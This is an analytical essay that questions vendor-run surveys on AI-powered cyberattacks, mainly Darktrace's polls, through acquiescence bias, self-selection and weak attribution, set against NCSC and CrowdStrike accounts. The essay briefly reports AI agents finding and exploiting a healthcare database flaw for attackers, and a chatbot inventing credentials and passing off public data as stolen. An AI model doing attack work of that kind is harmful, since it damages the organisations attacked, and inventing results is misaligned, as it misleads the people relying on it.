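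Cisco also asked about incidents in the past year that involved AI. It puts the share at "more than a third", and Mzekandaba reports 40%. Counting incidents is more concrete than asking about "impact", but respondents still had to judge whether the attacker had used AI.

Cisco scored each organization on what it protects, how fast it reacts and how well its teams work together. Among the 8% with the highest scores, which Cisco calls "Relentless Defenders", 79% said AI had sped up their threat detection by more than 50%. Among the rest, 47% said the same, which brings the share across all respondents to about half. The gap between the groups proves little, because speed was part of the score. The 47% is still notable because it comes from organizations with ordinary defenses.

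Faster detection is useful only if it reduces harm, and the results on harm were mixed. Among organizations that had increased their security spending, 41% saw fewer incidents, while 45% saw as many or more. These figures include attacks that didn't use AI, and organizations may well have increased their spending because attacks were already rising.

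## How far vendor-run surveys can be trusted

Most respondents who blamed AI for an incident, or for a year of attacks, had no good way to tell whether they were right.

### What a victim can observe

A company under attack can examine the phishing email, the login records, the malicious file and the traffic leaving its network. But if the attacker used a chatbot to research an accountant, translate a message or fix a bug in some malware, that work left no trace on the company's computers. *State of AI Cyber Security 2024* includes a hypothetical seven-stage attack that uses AI at every stage. The first two stages, researching the target and preparing the malware, happen largely outside the target's network.

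The visible signs of an AI-powered attack are ambiguous. A rapid series of break-in attempts, for example, could come from an AI agent or from the kind of scripts attackers have used for decades. Darktrace conceded in the same 2024 report that defenders have "few, if any, reliable methods" for recognizing AI-powered attacks. A year later, it called recognizing them "all but impossible" in a report that also gave the share of organizations feeling a significant impact from them.

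Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2016) warn in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that people are likely to overestimate things they have no direct knowledge of. They cite a US government survey of identity theft in which the median victim thought the thief had obtained $500 but reported losing $0. Both answers could be true, since banks often refund victims, but victims knew only their own losses from experience. Questions about AI-powered attacks are like the question about how much the thief obtained, because they concern what the attacker did.

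One kind of attack has become easier to attribute to AI. In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described criminals using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC considers these frameworks noisy and easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), though later versions may be stealthier. Investigators can sometimes also learn what the attacker told the AI to do. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike on the brief instructions an attacker gave an AI agent before it broke into a healthcare organization in Argentina. The agent took 90 minutes to find and exploit a flaw in how a database handled requests. The victim's own records would normally show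 the requests but not the instructions.

A respondent in late 2026 might have good grounds for blaming AI for a particular break-in, but most respondents in 2023 and 2024 were judging phishing emails and general trends without comparable evidence of AI's role.

### From the findings to the product

In its key findings for 2024, Darktrace puts confidence in traditional (non-AI) tools at 15%, counting only respondents who were "extremely confident". Later in the report, it writes that 51% were fairly confident in them. That 51% almost certainly includes the 15%, because Darktrace describes "the other half" as not very confident.

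The headline figure for AI-powered tools was 71%, which appears to combine the two highest of four grades of confidence. The two headline figures differ by 56 points, but the gap is 20 points when the same grades are counted for both. The 2025 report gives enough detail to check this. In that poll, 74.9% of respondents were significantly or extremely confident in AI-powered tools and 49.5% in traditional ones. The figures for "extremely confident" alone were 27.5% and 13.9%. Respondents trusted AI tools more, but about half also trusted traditional ones.

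In 2024, 96% of respondents agreed that AI-driven security products significantly improve the speed and efficiency of their organization's defenses. Another key finding described this as a belief that the products were "a must-have", but a product can improve speed and efficiency without being essential.

Darktrace also reported that 86% agreed with a single statement that generative AI alone would not improve protection against new threats and that other types of AI were needed too. In its guide *Writing Survey Questions*, Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, advises against asking about two things at once because the answers are hard to interpret. Agreement with either half of the statement helps Darktrace, which sells a product that combines several types of AI. The report also found that 88% preferred to buy new security features as part of a platform, which is how Darktrace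 sells its own.

In its 2025 report, Darktrace interprets an unfavorable result in a way that favors its own product. Only 21% of respondents expected reducing the number of alerts to be among the areas where AI would have the most impact. Darktrace suggests that this is because AI already does the job well, citing its own Cyber AI Analyst as an example. That may be right for some customers, but a high percentage would also have favored the product.

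This doesn't mean that Darktrace invented or altered the answers. It published the wording of many questions and the full range of responses, so readers can catch the problem with the 15%. Its 2025 report also carries a disclaimer that the findings rest on "subjective opinions", not independently verified data. Darktrace is less careful in its press releases and blog posts. In April 2026 it introduced the third poll by writing that security leaders were facing "a surge in AI-driven attacks", although the poll had recorded only their impressions.

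The sponsor's interest is a reason to distrust a survey's headline more than its percentages, though it can still affect the percentages through the choice of questions.

### The tendency to agree

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with almost any statement. Hill and Roberts measured it in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, using six surveys in the United States and China. They wrote two versions of each of 53 questions and randomly chose which version each person saw. For example, some people judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, while others judged the statement that he had not. Without acquiescence, both versions should have given the same estimate of how many people believed he had. The estimates differed on most questions, and in the worst cases the original wording inflated the estimate by 40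 or 50 percentage points.

Asking both versions also makes it possible to correct the result. Suppose that t is the true share of people who hold a belief, and that acquiescence adds b points to agreement with either version. Then:

share agreeing with the original = t + b

share disagreeing with the reversed version = t − b

In January 2024, 74% of respondents agreed with Darktrace's statement that AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact. If Darktrace had shown half the sample the opposite statement and 50% had disagreed with it, averaging the two results would give a corrected figure of 62%, with 12 points due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is shown. The 50% is invented, and nobody can make the real correction because Darktrace published only one version of the statement.

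Hill and Roberts suggest that people may agree by default when they are unsure or when a question goes beyond their experience. If so, acquiescence would be worse in questions about AI-powered attacks, because these are hard to recognize. Most of the statements in Darktrace's 2024 survey are also worded in the same direction, so someone who agreed with everything would report a significant impact from AI-powered threats, an unprepared organization and a strong belief in AI-powered products. An exception is the statement that the respondent's organization did not consider AI-powered threats a separate issue, since agreeing with it plays down the threat.

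Acquiescence bias is probably weaker among security professionals than among the general public. Pew Research Center notes that educated and well-informed people are less prone to it, and that it is weaker when people fill in a survey themselves. Both conditions probably apply to Darktrace's polls. Hill and Roberts also note that the bias matters most for rare beliefs, such as outlandish conspiracy theories. But they found it in online surveys too, even after removing people who failed attention checks. In Darktrace's polls, an effect of five or ten points would not be surprising, but one of 40 is unlikely.

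Academic surveys have the same problem. Hill and Roberts found 28 academic studies that had asked about false or conspiratorial claims, and 27 of them used agree-disagree, true-false or yes-no questions. Pew recommends offering a choice between two opposing statements, and the World Economic Forum's 2023 question on attackers and defenders is close to that format. Darktrace's four grades of readiness were also an improvement, but Pew advises keeping the wording identical when measuring change, so the new format made Darktrace's results harder to compare over time.

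### Who answers

Online polls also depend on who chooses to take part. Someone worried about AI-powered attacks may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about them. If p is the true share of affected people, and they are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, the poll will show:

reported share = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

Florêncio and Herley use a version of this formula to show how badly a survey can overestimate a rare crime. If 1% of people are victims and victims are five times as likely as others to respond, the survey will show almost 5%. They suspect this happened in a 2007 survey by the research company Gartner, which found a share of phishing victims about ten times as high as estimates from other methods.

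The error is smaller when the answer is common, but it can still be large. If affected people were twice as likely to respond to Darktrace's first poll, the true share would be about 59% rather than the reported 74%. If they were five times as likely, it would be about 36%. A fivefold difference in response rates seems improbable among people who take surveys for a reward, since the reward is the same whatever they think about AI.

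The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and a high one would limit how large k could be. Darktrace gives no response rate for any of its three polls, and the method notes, including Darktrace's for 2026, omit where the respondents came from. Readers therefore can't tell whether 1,540 people answered out of 3,000 invited or 100,000.

Respondents' job titles are uncertain too. Panel members usually report their own jobs, and they may earn more by claiming a senior one. In each Darktrace poll, nearly three in ten respondents were chief information officers, CISOs or other security executives. That share is much larger than in the profession, where a company with thousands of employees typically has one CISO. The pollster may have set a quota for executives, which is common practice, but some respondents may also have overstated their seniority.

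Language models make it easier to cheat on surveys. CyberEdge removes people who answer too fast or in a regular pattern, but a program could pass both checks by waiting between questions and having a model choose plausible answers. It could then collect many rewards under different names.

Even so, a moderate amount of fraud would not overturn the main results. If 10% of the answers behind the 74% came from fake respondents who chose at random, half of them would have agreed, and the share among real respondents would be about 77%. If all the fake respondents had agreed, it would be 71%. Small percentages are much less reliable. In 2024, only 4.9% strongly disagreed that their organization was unprepared, and if 10% of respondents were fake and chose at random among four answers, they could account for 2.5 of those points.

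A probability sample avoids several of these problems because researchers select the participants rather than relying on volunteers. Florêncio and Herley describe how the US Survey of Consumer Finances selected 3,824 households with equal probability, then added 438 from two much wealthier groups and worked hard to keep their refusal rate low. The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey also starts with a random sample of businesses and other organizations. But random selection doesn't help respondents recognize AI, so even a precise estimate could reflect their mistaken beliefs.

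### Lies and large losses

Florêncio and Herley conclude that cybercrime surveys cannot be trusted at all. But their harshest criticisms concern estimates of money lost, and most of those criticisms do not apply to the surveys on AI.

When a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses for a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total. In the identity theft survey, the researchers threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total. Understatements can't cancel out a large exaggeration, because losses can't fall below zero but have no upper limit.

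Each person counts once in a percentage, so one respondent who lies among Darktrace's 1,800 can move a result by less than 0.06 percentage points, however extreme the lie. It also doesn't matter that a few victims suffer most of the losses, because the polls count people and not dollars.

The arguments about self-selection, dishonest answers and vague categories do apply to percentages. Florêncio and Herley warn that unclear categories encourage people to include experiences the researchers didn't mean to count. One respondent in the identity theft survey tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property. The term "AI-powered threat" is at least as vague and could include any unusually well-written phishing email.

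It is reasonable to disregard a survey's estimate of losses if the survey doesn't disclose its methods, because a single unchecked answer can ruin the estimate. A poll that reports percentages without giving its response rate or explaining how it recruited respondents still deserves some weight, but less than one that provides both.

### What attackers were doing

In January 2024, 74% of Darktrace's respondents reported a significant impact from AI threats, but the company's researchers were more cautious. They had seen threats grow, but wrote in *State of AI Cyber Security 2024* that it was difficult to be certain how much of the growth came from generative AI. They called AI agents' decision-making "relatively rudimentary" but wrote that attackers might soon be able to use AI to scan for exploitable weaknesses. Splunk had also seen attackers make little use of generative AI in 2023.

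Phishing is the best candidate for a real early effect of AI on attacks. Darktrace counted 135% more "novel social engineering attacks" against its email customers over the course of 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming popular. The timing is consistent with attackers using AI but doesn't show that AI wrote the messages, and Darktrace sells email protection. In its 2025 report, Darktrace wrote that attackers had mainly used generative AI for large numbers of fairly simple attacks, such as convincing phishing emails, and other types of AI for more sophisticated purposes on a smaller scale.

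In Darktrace's third poll, which it was finishing in November 2025, 73% of respondents reported a significant impact from AI-powered threats. But AI hacking tools were still unreliable at the time. *November cyber roundup*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, cites a Google paper that found existing tools "not all that successful" and still in testing. Anthropic acknowledged that its chatbot had made up usernames and passwords and presented public information as stolen secrets.

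On November 3, 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping software makers find and fix far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, the agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems.

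The attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited old weaknesses. The NCSC wrote that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Johnson reports that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents, some of them using older open models with weak safeguards.

The NCSC's account is better evidence than a poll because it is based on incidents and the agency has no product to sell. But neither Martin nor Johnson gives a number for the rise, and the agency knows only about incidents that it finds or that others report. Investigators can also spot a noisy tool more easily than a chatbot's improvements to an email, so the rise may partly reflect which attacks they can recognize.

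Early respondents were probably answering a different question from the one readers had in mind. Darktrace's exposure question got 74% in January 2024, which would be hard to reconcile with what the company's own researchers wrote if the question measured successful AI-powered attacks. The figure more plausibly reflects a mixture of better phishing, time spent on preparation and general concern about AI. Any respondents who meant that AI agents were already breaking into their systems were almost certainly wrong, or at least very early.

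The polls did better as forecasts. In September 2024, 90% of Darktrace's respondents expected AI-powered threats to have a significant impact on their organization one to two years later. The rise that the NCSC describes began at the very end of that period. It affected several sectors, far short of 90% of organizations, but the respondents were right about the direction when attackers' tools were still poor.

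### What the polls are good for

Polls are a good way to learn what security professionals believe, and those beliefs influence what they buy. The share of Darktrace's respondents who made adding AI-powered tools a priority rose from 59% in the first poll to 64% in the second. Executives were especially keen on such tools, while SecOps practitioners were more interested in training employees and connecting the tools they already had. Incident reports can't be used to find such disagreements inside companies, and respondents can describe their spending plans without knowing what software an attacker used.

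Results are also more convincing when sponsors with different interests reach them separately. In mid-2023, Splunk and the World Economic Forum both found that most respondents expected generative AI to favor attackers. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, recently took a similar view of the short term because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

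But polls can also agree because they share an error. Florêncio and Herley cite surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female sexual partners as women report male ones. The true averages must be equal in a closed population with as many men as women, yet surveys in several countries show the same gap. Much of it comes from a few men who claim very high totals. Polls on AI attacks could agree for a similar reason, since their respondents read the same news and have the same trouble telling whether an attacker used AI.
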